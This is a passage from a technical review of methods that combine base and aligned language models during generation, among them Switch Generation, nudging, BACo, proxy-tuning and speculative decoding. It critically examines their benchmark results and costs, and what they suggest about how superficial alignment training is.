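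$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=(1-\pi_t)\,p_{\text{small}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\pi_t\,p_{\text{assistant}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability of calling the assistant, which the program calculates from the small model's internal state. Training makes the example answers as likely as possible. Suppose the next word in an example has a probability of 0.1 under the small model and 0.6 under the assistant. With $\pi_t=0.2$ the mixture gives it 0.2, and with $\pi_t=0.9$ it gives 0.55, so training pushes $\pi_t$ up at this point. Nobody has to label which model should write. When generating, the assistant writes wherever $\pi_t$ passes a threshold.

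The small model in these pairs is already tuned for the task, and the assistant is larger or more specialised, so they are not a base model and its aligned version. On 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a tuned Llama-7B scored 34.5%, Llemma-34B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, scored 14.5%, and the two together scored 43.5%. Proxy-tuning reached 58.5% when all its models had that mathematical pretraining, so a learned router was not always better.

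Co-LLM learns only to predict the next token of a reference answer. Its training includes no feedback on the quality of the answers it helps to write.

### How the switcher learns

Feng and colleagues close that gap with Switch Generation, published in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. They use three checkpoints from the training of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: the base model (Llama-3.1-8B), the version after instruction tuning, and the aligned version after preference training and reinforcement learning. A fourth 8B model, the switcher, reads the question and the answer so far, which is marked to show which model wrote each part. It then outputs the number of the model that should write the next 50 tokens.

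They make each training example in four steps:

1. The three models write part of an answer, with a random choice of model for each segment. The part covers between 10% and 90% of the maximum length.
2. Each model writes one more segment from that same point, which gives three versions.
3. The program completes each version 32 times, again choosing models at random, and scores the finished answers with the task's own measure.
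4. The model whose segment led to the best average score becomes the correct label.

One example takes 96 finished answers. With 10,000 examples per task, that comes to nearly a million answers for each task.

Single labels must still be noisy. If about half the completions are right, an average over 32 of them has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points. If one model's segment led to 17 correct answers and another's to 15, the first would get the label even though the difference could easily be chance. Ten thousand examples should average out much of this noise. *FutureBridge* (2026), which trains a selector for a small and a large model, avoids the problem by scoring every candidate token against one fixed continuation that leads to a correct answer, so only the candidate changes.

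Each label also reflects a segment's value when randomly chosen models write the rest of the answer, but in use the switcher picks those models. A rough but informative segment from the base model may be worth more when a suitable model follows it. The image method MSDDA makes a similar compromise by scoring each step as if the base model would finish the picture.

The aligned model always writes the first and last segments, and the switcher chooses which model writes each segment in between. An answer of under 50 tokens therefore comes entirely from the aligned model.

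### Results on 18 datasets

Feng and colleagues trained one switcher on all the tasks together (the shared switcher) and a separate one for each task (the task switchers). They compared both with the three models alone and with eight other ways of combining models. Switch Generation scored highest on 13 of 18 datasets, with an average relative improvement of 12.9% over the other methods. In their one-sided tests, 10 of the 13 wins were significant at the 5% level. The wins on GSM8K, a test of recent facts called WikiDYK, and a test of sycophancy were not.

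The table covers the nine tasks they chose because earlier research suggested that a base model might help.

| Task | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned | Best other combination | Shared switcher | Task switcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiDYK (recent facts) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 10.4 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 39.2 |
| AbstainQA (declining to answer) | 62.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 74.2 |
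| Avoiding sycophancy | 12.8 | 13.0 | 16.4 | 15.2 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| GuessBench (creative guessing) | 2.0 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Poems | 24.6 | 49.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Pluralism (range of views) | 32.2 | 58.9 | 50.9 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 53.2 |
| Random numbers (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Variety of film reviews | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 19.6 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

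The largest gain over the aligned model is on AbstainQA, a test of only 178 questions, where the score rises from 44.4 to 74.2. But the base model alone scores 62.9 there, so the combination beats the better of the two models by 11 points.

This table includes four of Switch Generation's five losses: poems, pluralism, random numbers and the variety of film reviews. The fifth was on Alpaca, a test of following instructions, where the aligned model did best. Switch Generation did worst against its rivals on creativity and variety, which are among the main reasons for bringing back a base model. It still produced far more varied film reviews than the aligned model.

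The shared switcher beat every other method on only two of these nine tasks, sycophancy and GuessBench. On AbstainQA, it scored below the base model. So most of the wins in this group depend on a switcher trained for that task.

All the models also scored surprisingly low. The aligned model solved 56.8% of GSM8K problems, while Meta's own aligned version of the same base model solved 87% of a small sample in the nudging tests by Gan and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the aligned model scored 10.4%, about the same as random guessing. Many of its answers were probably cut short or in the wrong format. If so, some of Switch Generation's gain may come from finishing answers properly, which a switcher trained on scores would learn to encourage.

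### What training the switcher adds

Feng and colleagues reran five tasks with other switching rules and segment lengths. The untuned switcher is the aligned model, asked to choose the next writer without being trained to do so. The last column gives the unweighted mean of the five scores.

| Setting | TruthfulQA | Pluralism | GSM8K | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | PopQA (facts) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
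| Aligned model alone | 29.0 | 50.9 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 31.2 | 40.6 |
| Random switching | 27.1 | 54.8 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 27.9 | 41.5 |
| Untuned switcher | 31.1 | 53.1 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 32.1 | 41.2 |
| Trained, 50 tokens | 39.2 | 53.2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 37.7 | 49.6 |
| Trained, 100 tokens | 30.3 | 53.3 | 44.7 | 40.4 | 32.0 | 40.1 |
| Trained, 30 tokens | 35.8 | 55.7 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 33.8 | 46.2 |
| Trained, 10 tokens | 31.0 | 54.5 | 51.4 | 48.7 | 32.8 | 43.7 |

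Training the model that chooses who writes next accounts for about eight of the nine points that the combination gains over the aligned model. In BACo, by contrast, random routing achieved most of the benefit. The likely reason is that BACo aims for variety, which almost any mixture of two models adds, while Switch Generation aims for correct answers, which depend on the right model writing the right part.

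The effect varies by task, though. On BBH, random switching gives about three quarters of the gain. On pluralism, random switching scores 54.8 and the trained switcher scores 53.2, although Feng and colleagues write that training helped on all five tasks.

On GSM8K, the score is 59.6 with 50-token segments, but only 52.2 with 30-token segments and 44.7 with 100-token segments. That advantage is suspiciously large. If the same switcher, trained on 50-token segments, was used at every length, then part of the drop comes from using it on lengths it wasn't trained on. On Pluralism, the best score was 56.8, with 20-token segments.

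More importantly, it's unclear whether the benefit comes from using several models or from training on the task's scores. The switcher, an 8B model, learned from about a million scored answers per task, while the three checkpoints got no such training. A fair comparison would put the same effort into training the aligned model directly, but the experiments don't include one. Fine-tuning the aligned model on Switch Generation's outputs recovered more than half the gain, so a single model can evidently achieve much of it.

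### Which model writes which part

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o label each segment by its function, such as recalling knowledge, reasoning or following instructions. They checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with 86. The base model's segments were most often knowledge recall, and the aligned model's were most often reasoning. The aligned model wrote more of the beginnings and endings, while the base and fine-tuned models wrote more of the middle.

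The pattern of positions is partly built in, because the aligned model has to write the first and last segments. This rule covers a larger share of a shorter answer. It could also affect each model's role, because an answer usually restates the request first and gives its facts later.

The base model is not necessarily better at facts just because it writes them. On its own, the aligned model did much better on PopQA than the base model, though the base model may recall more once the aligned model has written a sensible opening. The switcher's training data record what happened when each model continued from the same point, so sorting those results by the kind of segment would show whether having the base model write the facts led to better answers.

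Feng and colleagues also looked for useful patterns, such as a base segment followed by a fine-tuned one and then an aligned one. They compared each pattern's frequency with its benefit, defined as the average score of answers with the pattern minus the average score of answers without it. They found a positive correlation with an $R^2$ of 0.017 and concluded that the switcher learns to use helpful patterns more often.

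That figure doesn't support the conclusion. A pattern's benefit explains only 1.7% of the variation in its frequency, which is a correlation of about 0.13. Three models can form 27 patterns of three segments, so the three groups of tasks give at most 81 data points. Even with 81, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in four. The measure of benefit is also unreliable, since a long answer contains more patterns and may be long because the question was hard. The switcher's lead over random switching is better evidence that it learned something.

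### Problems that no single model solved

On TruthfulQA, AbstainQA and BBH, Switch Generation got 10.7% of problems right that all three models had got wrong. It got 8.2% wrong that at least one of them had got right. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of new skills.

One of the paper's examples is to find the sum of the odd numbers from 11 to 39. The base model answered a different question several times, and the fine-tuned model gave 250 without showing any steps. The aligned model listed the numbers but left out 25 and 35, which it called even. Switch Generation listed all 15 numbers and correctly answered 375.

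The aligned model might also have got this right on a second try. All the models sample their words, so some problems will look newly solved only because they were tried again. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of solving a certain kind of problem. All three would fail on 51% of these problems, and one more attempt by any of them would solve a fifth of those, or 10% of the total. The published comparison has no control for this, such as a fourth answer from the aligned model.

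Extra attempts can't easily explain the losses, however. In the same example, the fourth attempt would fail on 39% of problems that at least one earlier attempt had solved. Switch Generation failed on only 8.2%, and its single answer was right slightly more often than the answer a perfect judge would pick from the three models' answers. New skills might explain this strong result. The switcher might also have learned how each task is scored, for example by steering answers on AbstainQA towards declining.

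### Other tasks and other models

The shared switcher also worked on tasks and models it was not trained on. It beat the three checkpoints and two other ways of combining them on five of six new tasks, by 3.9% on average. With the base, fine-tuned and aligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 66.6 on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.3 for the best single model, and 73.7 on BBH, compared with 70.7.

Switch Generation also worked with only the base and aligned versions of the original models. It scored 32.6 on TruthfulQA, compared with 29.0 for the aligned model alone and 34.0 for all three checkpoints, so the fine-tuned version was useful but not essential there. None of these transfer tests included random switching, which had produced most of the gain on BBH in the original experiment.

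The method does less well when the models aren't stages of one training process. Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran it on two other groups in *MoCo*, a software library for combining models. With three models tuned on different data, it averaged 0.493 over six kinds of task, below the best single model's 0.549. With aligned models from three different developers, it averaged 0.625, above the best single model's 0.582. Scores on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 0.553 to 0.412 in the first group and from 0.614 to 0.395 in the second, perhaps because switching models partway through a function easily breaks it. These runs used default settings and were not meant to reproduce the original results.

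The same experiments come close to providing the missing control for extra attempts. The researchers always used eight models but varied how many were distinct, from one model repeated eight times to eight different ones. Scores rose with the number of distinct models, so extra attempts don't explain all the benefit of combining models in general. This result may not hold for a base model and its aligned version, which have much more in common.

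*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also describes a theoretical limit on routers that only choose between models. Suppose that, after any partial answer, at least one model's next token loses no more than $\Delta$ of the reward still achievable. A router that always finds that model then loses at most $T\Delta$ over an answer of $T$ tokens. But the condition fails if there is even one possible partial answer after which every model's next token loses more than $\Delta$.

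Their router therefore contributes to the text as well. At each token, it picks one specialist model and adds its own logits to that model's:

$$z=z_{\text{router}}+z_{\text{selected}} .$$

It first learns which specialist to pick, using only the tokens on which the specialists disagree. It then trains on preferred and rejected answers with the specialists held fixed, which teaches it to correct them where they are weak. In tests on mathematics, code and instruction-following, it beat routers that only choose between specialists. Switch Generation cannot correct its checkpoints, so if all three would write a bad next segment, the switcher can only pick the least bad one.

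## How the schemes compare in design, results and running cost

The table compares the main hard-switching and blending schemes. Its "extra training" column covers only what a developer needs beyond the base and tuned models.

| Scheme | Medium | Which model goes first | What triggers a change | Length of a turn | Extra training | What the base model contributes | What the aligned model contributes |
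|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined generation | Images | Base | A fixed step number | One handover, after 10 or 20 of 40 steps | None | Composition and variety | Finish and appeal |
| Annealed importance guidance | Images | Both, with the base at full weight | Nothing; the weight follows a schedule | Shared steps | None | Composition | Appeal, mostly in late steps |
| Proxy-tuning | Text | All three models | Nothing | Shared tokens | None | Most of the knowledge | The offset from a small tuned pair |
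| DeRa | Text | Both | Nothing; the weight is fixed | Shared tokens | None | The starting point, usually an instruction-tuned model | The direction of change |
| Nudging | Text | Usually the aligned model | The base model's top probability falls below 0.3 or 0.4 | One aligned word, then base text until it is unsure again | None | Most facts and reasoning | Openings, layout and linking words |
| Weak-to-strong decoding | Text | Small aligned model | The base model finds the last six draft tokens likely enough | One handover, within 512 tokens | Optional tuning of the small model | The rest of the answer | The opening |
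| BACo | Text | Aligned | The base model is unsure and the next token isn't punctuation or formatting | At least one word | None | Words with several plausible choices | Layout, endings and most other words |
| Switch Generation | Text | Aligned | A trained model's choice | 50 tokens | An 8B switcher | Often factual recall | Often reasoning, plus the first and last segments |

### Head-to-head results

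Fei and colleagues used 200 questions from each of their eleven benchmarks to compare nudging with two kinds of blending: proxy-tuning and an ensemble that averages the probabilities of the large base model and the small aligned one. The table also gives averages without the coin-flip and last-letter puzzles, which had a large effect on nudging's earlier results.

| Family | Benchmarks | Nudging | Proxy-tuning | Ensemble |
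|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | All eleven | 58.0 | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| | Without the two puzzles | 60.3 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma-2 | All eleven | 70.9 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| | Without the two puzzles | 72.3 | 68.4 | 71.1 |
| OLMo | All eleven | 42.0 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| | Without the two puzzles | 45.8 | 38.1 | 39.9 |

Nudging had the highest average score in every model family, but its lead with Gemma-2 came largely from the last-letter puzzle, where it scored 86.0, the ensemble 49.3 and proxy-tuning 25.3. Without the puzzles, nudging beat the Gemma-2 ensemble by only about one point, and proxy-tuning beat nudging on all three arithmetic tests. Fei and colleagues limited the ensemble to each model's five most likely tokens, and proxy-tuning to tokens in all three models' top 100. These limits probably changed few choices, since the program always took the most likely token.

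Feng and colleagues compared Switch Generation with eight other ways of combining models, two from each of four types. Averaged over 18 datasets, routing scored 31.2, merging the models' weights into one network 29.9, exchanging text between models 26.3, and combining logits 19.0. They concluded that routing is the best way to combine base and aligned models.

Their own figures give reason to doubt this. The aligned model alone scores 32.7 on the same average, higher than any of the four types. The best of the eight methods, a form of weight merging, scored 35.9, but the other merging method scored only about 24, which lowered the average for merging. Also, "routing" here means choosing one model to write the whole answer, so neither routing method involves a handover.

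The low score for logit methods is weak evidence about proxy-tuning. Feng and colleagues had three models of the same size, so they couldn't transfer an offset from a small pair to a large model. Instead, they added the difference between the best and worst models' logits to the best model's logits. When the best model is the aligned one and the worst is the base, this is extrapolation with a weight of 2, which is closer to DeRa than to proxy-tuning.

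In the BACo experiments, Wang and colleagues found that averaging the two models' predictions contributed nothing to the Pareto frontier on NoveltyBench. They report no Coverage for this method, which suggests they ran it at only one setting. A single point would have had little chance of making up a large share of the frontier.

These comparisons can't be combined into a ranking, because the model sizes, tasks and settings differed, and BACo aims for varied answers rather than one correct answer. In each comparison, the researchers who designed one method also chose the tasks and ran the competing methods, and their own method came out ahead. This can happen without bad faith, since people tend to spend more effort on getting their own method to work.

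### Memory, caches and time

Splitting generation between two models usually means keeping both sets of weights in memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 GiB at two bytes per parameter. Wang and colleagues measured a peak of 15.1 GiB for the aligned model alone and 29.2 GiB for BACo. Nudging and weak-to-strong decoding add less memory because their aligned models are small. Switch Generation needs four 8B models, including the switcher.

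Sorokin and colleagues name the need for a second set of weights as the main limitation of combined generation. Combined generation doesn't add much time, because only one image model runs at each step. Only the base model uses classifier-free guidance, which takes two passes per step. A 40-step SDXL image split equally between the two models therefore takes 60 passes, compared with 40 for the tuned model alone and 80 for the base model alone.

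Passing text between models also takes extra computation. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token it has processed, so that it needn't process the whole text again to generate the next one. Each model has its own cache, which lacks the tokens the other model has just generated. The receiving model has to process those tokens before it takes over. It can do so in a single pass, but frequent switching requires many such passes.

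In weak-to-strong decoding, the base model fills its cache when it checks the draft, and Song and colleagues point out that it can reuse this cache to continue the answer. They didn't manage to build the whole method in vLLM, a popular program for running language models efficiently, because the code was too complex.

BACo's best router uses both models' predictions, so both may have to run for every token. On one A100 graphics processor, an answer took 22.9 seconds with BACo, 9.8 seconds with the aligned model alone and 25.5 seconds with the averaged predictions. Some other ways of getting variety are even slower, such as asking the aligned model for one new answer after another in the same conversation, which took 90.5 seconds per answer.

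Nudging can be much faster than the ensemble or proxy-tuning because the small model writes so little. On 100 arithmetic problems with Gemma-2, Fei and colleagues measured 286 seconds for nudging, 3,026 for the ensemble and 5,330 for proxy-tuning. The programs they timed kept no cache, so the models had to process the text from the beginning for every request.

The number of requests explains most of the difference. For an answer of $L$ tokens, nudging sends about $0.1L$ requests to each of two models, the ensemble sends $L$ to each of two, and proxy-tuning sends $L$ to each of three. These counts predict a ratio of 1 to 10 to 15, and the measured ratio was 1 to 10.6 to 18.6. With caches, the slower methods would no longer reprocess the text for each token, so the gap should be much smaller.

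The version of nudging without caches is also wasteful. The base model writes 16 tokens per request, and the program throws away everything after the first uncertain position. If a fraction $R_N$ of the final tokens are nudges and each request produces $L_r$ tokens, the share of base tokens discarded is at most

$$\frac{L_r}{1/R_N+L_r-1}.$$

For Llama-2 on open-ended requests, $R_N$ was 15.7%, which implies that the program discards 75% of the base model's tokens. The measured share was 73%, so the base model wrote nearly four tokens for every one the program kept.

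A version with caches avoids most of this. Llama-2-70B nudged by the 7B chat model ran at 0.87 times the speed of the 70B model alone, or about 15% more time per token. That figure depends on the chat model being much smaller than the base model. The chat model drafts up to 16 tokens for each word it contributes, which would be slow if it were as large as the base model.

### Mismatched tokenisers

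When two models have different tokenisers, switching between them in the middle of a word may produce a broken word. Wang and colleagues found mismatches even between base and aligned versions of one model, mostly around punctuation, special tokens and rare words. This is why BACo switches only between words.

Blending models with different tokenisers byte by byte is slow. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) notes that if an average token is four bytes long, the program makes four predictions where it previously made one. Predicting the largest set of tokens that all the vocabularies share could be faster.

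Predicting bytes also allows other combinations, including routing between models with different tokenisers. Hayase and colleagues combined three models this way, and the result always beat the average of the three and was competitive with the best of them on each task.

Proxy-tuning is also harder to use with models behind a paid service. Fei and colleagues note that most services return about five token probabilities per step. Proxy-tuning needs a list of probabilities from each of three models, and these short lists may have no token in common, whereas nudging needs only the top token's probability.

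### Small adapters instead of a second model

An aligned model can be stored as a small adapter to the base model instead of a complete second copy. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers leave each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and train two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so the tuned model uses $W+BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The program can apply the adapter to get the aligned model and leave it out to get the base.

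Wang and colleagues propose running the aligned model as an adapter on the base model for BACo, but they didn't test it. This would save nearly all the memory needed for a second set of weights, but it wouldn't save the time needed to run both versions. Each version would also still need its own cache, because the adapter changes the intermediate results. They suggest sharing caches to save more, but didn't test that either. The main obstacle is that someone has to train the aligned model as an adapter, while developers usually release a full set of changed weights.

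### One model drafts and the other checks

Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up a single large model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one calculates their probabilities in one pass. The program accepts each drafted token with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{p_{\text{large}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{draft}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right).$$

At the first rejected token, the scheme discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did, with each token's chance proportional to the difference. The output then has exactly the same distribution as text the large model writes alone.

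That guarantee means ordinary speculative decoding can't align a base model. In the earlier three-token example, the aligned model gives the first token a probability of 94% and the base model gives it 41%. If the aligned model drafts that token and the base model checks it, the program accepts it 44% of the time, which brings its probability back to 41%. The aligned model affects only the speed, and decoding is slow when the two models match poorly. *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary use, where developers have to retrain the draft model each time they tune the large one.

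Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, changed the rule so that the draft model's alignment survives the check. Under the standard rule, preference tuning of a 125-million-parameter draft model cut the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%. They instead accept a token with probability $\min(1,\,p_L/p_S)$, where $p_L$ is the large base model and $p_S$ is the draft model before preference tuning. The tuned version $p_S^{+}$ writes the draft, and the program draws replacements in proportion to

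$$p_S^{+}\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{p_L}{p_S}-1\right).$$

Preference tuning therefore doesn't make a token more likely to fail the check just by making it more common. The intended result is $p_L\,p_S^{+}/p_S$, the same formula as proxy-tuning.

Li and colleagues state as a theorem that this gives the large model's ideal preference-tuned distribution if the draft model is ideally tuned. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice. The condition is also insufficient, because $p_L\,p_S^{+}/p_S$ must also sum to one over all tokens.

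Suppose an answer is either A or B. The draft model gives each a 50% probability before tuning, and ideal tuning raises A to 80%. The large base model gives A only 20%. Ideal tuning of the large model would multiply its probabilities for A and B by the same factors, 1.6 and 0.4, so both products would be 0.32. Rescaling them gives A 50%. The new rule accepts a drafted A 40% of the time and replaces every rejected A with B, so A's final probability is $0.8\times0.4=32\%$.

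The experiments used requests from HH-RLHF and answers of at most 128 tokens. Each cell in the table gives a reward model's score and the time per answer. Best-of-$N$ generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score from a smaller reward model.

| Large base model | Alone | Standard speculative decoding | Reward-shifted | Best-of-$N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63, 6.5 s | 5.74, 7.6 s | 6.14, 10.7 s | 6.37, 58.0 s |
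| OPT-6.7B | 3.21, 5.5 s | 2.00, 3.1 s | 3.88, 7.8 s | 3.28, 22.7 s |
| OPT-13B | 3.13, 9.5 s | 3.85, 14.9 s | 4.06, 13.6 s | 3.49, 69.4 s |

The paper's method raises reward in less time than writing many answers. Its reported speedups of 2.9 to 5.4 times are relative to best-of-$N$, and it took 42% to 65% longer than the base model alone.

The rewards are doubtful. Standard speculative decoding should leave the base model's distribution unchanged, yet the average reward fell by 1.21 for OPT-6.7B and rose by 0.72 for OPT-13B. These changes are at least about as large as the new method's gains. Either the scores, which come from a single run, are very noisy or something differed between the programs.

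*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) works with whole answers and a separate reward model. A small model writes several answers, and the program scores each one as

$$r(c,x)+\beta\log\frac{p_L(x\mid c)}{p_S(x\mid c)}.$$

The program then chooses among the small model's answers, favouring those with higher scores. The second term corrects for the small model having written them. This method avoids rescaling at every token, but it is approximate because it can only choose from the answers it has. If the small model rarely writes answers that the large model would rate highly, the program needs many attempts.

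### Distilling the joint outputs into one model

A developer can also use both models only to produce training data. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on Switch Generation's answers, and it kept 57.5% of the gain with a quarter of the inference compute. The quarter comes from counting models (one instead of three checkpoints and a switcher), not from measuring time.

The full system must still generate the training answers, so distillation saves computation overall only if the resulting model gets enough use. Distillation also makes the balance between the two models harder to change. With BACo, a user can change the threshold for each request, but adjusting a distilled model would require new training data and another round of fine-tuning.

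## What the schemes show about what alignment training changes

Nudging comes close to a large aligned model's scores even though a small aligned model writes only about a tenth of the tokens, and weak-to-strong decoding needs an aligned model only for the opening of a response. Both results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users.

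The argument from shared generation is that alignment mostly selects a style and an opening that the base model could already continue. Its premises are that a base model and its aligned version prefer the same next token at most positions, and that where they differ, inserting the aligned model's choice restores the aligned behaviour and the base model can carry on from there.

This combines three claims: alignment training changes the model's output at few token positions, it adds little ability, and its effect is easy to separate from the rest of the model. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

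### A thousand examples and a count of changed tokens

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment teaches only a format, a small set of examples should be enough to teach it. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a fiction-writing forum, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in the style of a helpful assistant.

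Crowd workers compared the tuned model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated the tuned model at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. A small dataset can clearly improve a strong base model a great deal, but the comparison suggests that further training could still help substantially.

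Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the changes directly. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results.

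Lin and colleagues call the remaining positions shifted. The tokens there were often part of apologies and safety warnings, or words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", which shape an answer without adding facts. Names and facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed. The models' predictions also became more similar as an answer went on.

In an answer of 300 tokens, these small shares amount to about 67 places where the base model would have ranked a different token first, including about 23 where the chat model's token was outside the base model's top three.

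Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the same style without any tuning. Their method, URIAL, aligns a base model in context, using a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that includes three sample answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version. Llama-2-70B also scored higher than its chat version (4.74 against 4.67), but the smaller Llama-2-7B scored lower than its chat version (4.33 against 4.47).

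The prompt depends partly on alignment training, because Lin and colleagues modelled its sample answers on the structured lists that ChatGPT tends to write. They accept that coding, mathematics and agent work may still require tuning.

### Fewer plausible continuations

A ranking of tokens doesn't show how widely a model spreads its probability. *LLM Probability Concentration* measures this with the branching factor,

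$$B=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\,H(x_{1:N}\mid c)\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole answer and $N$ is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is as uncertain at each step, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of 62 billion equally likely openings and the aligned model about six. This is a large change in output, even if the most likely token often stays the same.

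The drop in branching factor comes from more than one stage of training. In the 7B version of OLMo-2, instruction tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning.

The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, even in base models and even after a prompt of random characters. To find out why, the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and aligned models. Models therefore seem to narrow their options by continuing their own text, while alignment determines how narrow those options are at the start. This may partly explain why Lin and colleagues found that base and aligned models agree more late in an answer, when both have fewer options.

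In their nudging experiment with Llama-3-70B, the researchers also found that the branching factor dropped after the aligned model's words. They conclude that alignment steers a model towards narrow paths that already exist in the base model.

The random-token test gives this some support by showing that unexpected words alone don't narrow a model's options. But an aligned model read the question and the answer so far before choosing each word it gave the base model, rather than supplying a stock opening such as "Sure". The test shows that a base model can follow this guidance, but it doesn't show that the base model needs only a change of style.

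### Where the models agree

Lin and colleagues measured agreement along text that the aligned model had written. An opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" makes the base model likely to continue in the same style. The base model would rarely begin that way on its own, so most of the measured positions are ones it would seldom reach. The measurement shows that a base model can follow an aligned answer, which is what a handover requires, but it is weaker evidence about how similar the two models' own answers would be.

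*Sparse but Critical* compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained to reason through reinforcement learning, using answers from the trained versions. The version trained with the DAPO method made almost the same predictions as the base model at more than 83% of positions. The share was more than 98% for the SimpleRL version, which stayed closer to the base model during training.

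In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, with those of an 8B reasoning model on text the base model had written. Disagreement was again concentrated in a few tokens, and the sharpest disagreements were mostly in the first fifth of the answer. At least in mathematics, then, the pattern also holds when the base model writes the text.

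How many positions change depends on the kind of training. *Sparse but Critical* reports many more changed positions after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found the same in two versions of a 14B Qwen3 model. Tokens moved an average of 0.98 places in the ranking after reinforcement learning and much further after supervised fine-tuning. Yet in two of the three pairs that Lin and colleagues tested, the aligned model had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, and few tokens shifted. Those were chat models, so learning to imitate long solutions may change more positions than learning to chat.

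There is also a mathematical reason why reinforcement learning changes few positions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, shows that the size of the training signal on the logits for one token is

$$2\,|w_t|\,\big(1-p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $w_t$ depends mainly on how well the answer scored compared with other attempts. For the same $w_t$, a token with a probability of 0.99 gets one fiftieth of the signal of a token with a probability of 0.5. Most tokens in an answer are close to certain, so training barely changes them, whatever it is teaching. Few changed positions are therefore to be expected even when training teaches something new.

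Rare tokens matter a great deal to that training. When the Qwen team limited the practice answers to the most likely tokens, those making up the top 95% of the probability, the trained model did substantially worse.

### Choices that are likely one by one but not together

Alignment training can change a model's answers substantially by changing only a small share of tokens. Suppose an aligned answer differs from what the base model would write at ten tokens, and the base model gives the aligned model's choice at each one a probability of 0.1. Each choice is plausible on its own, but the probability that the base model would make all ten unaided is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. The two models would almost never write the same answer, even if they agreed on every other token.

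Reasoning models follow this pattern. Where the DAPO model's predictions differed clearly from the base model's, its top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 1% under the base model. The Qwen team concludes that training mostly reorders options that were already plausible under the base model. In the substitution test, about 38 substitutions per solution raised the base model's score from 8% to 25%. If each substituted token had a probability of 0.3 under the base model, that model would make all 38 choices about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

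This probability overstates the difference in one way, because it covers only one exact sequence of choices. Other wording might work just as well, and the base model solved 8% of those problems without help. The important measure is how often the base model reaches a good answer by any route, which can't be determined from the number of changed tokens.

The inserted tokens also come from a fully trained model. Recording ten choices that each have a probability of 0.1 takes only about 33 bits, roughly four letters of text, but making those choices takes the whole trained model, which processes the question and everything written so far. The small number of inserted tokens therefore doesn't show that what the model learned in training is superficial.

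### Swapping tokens between base and reasoning models

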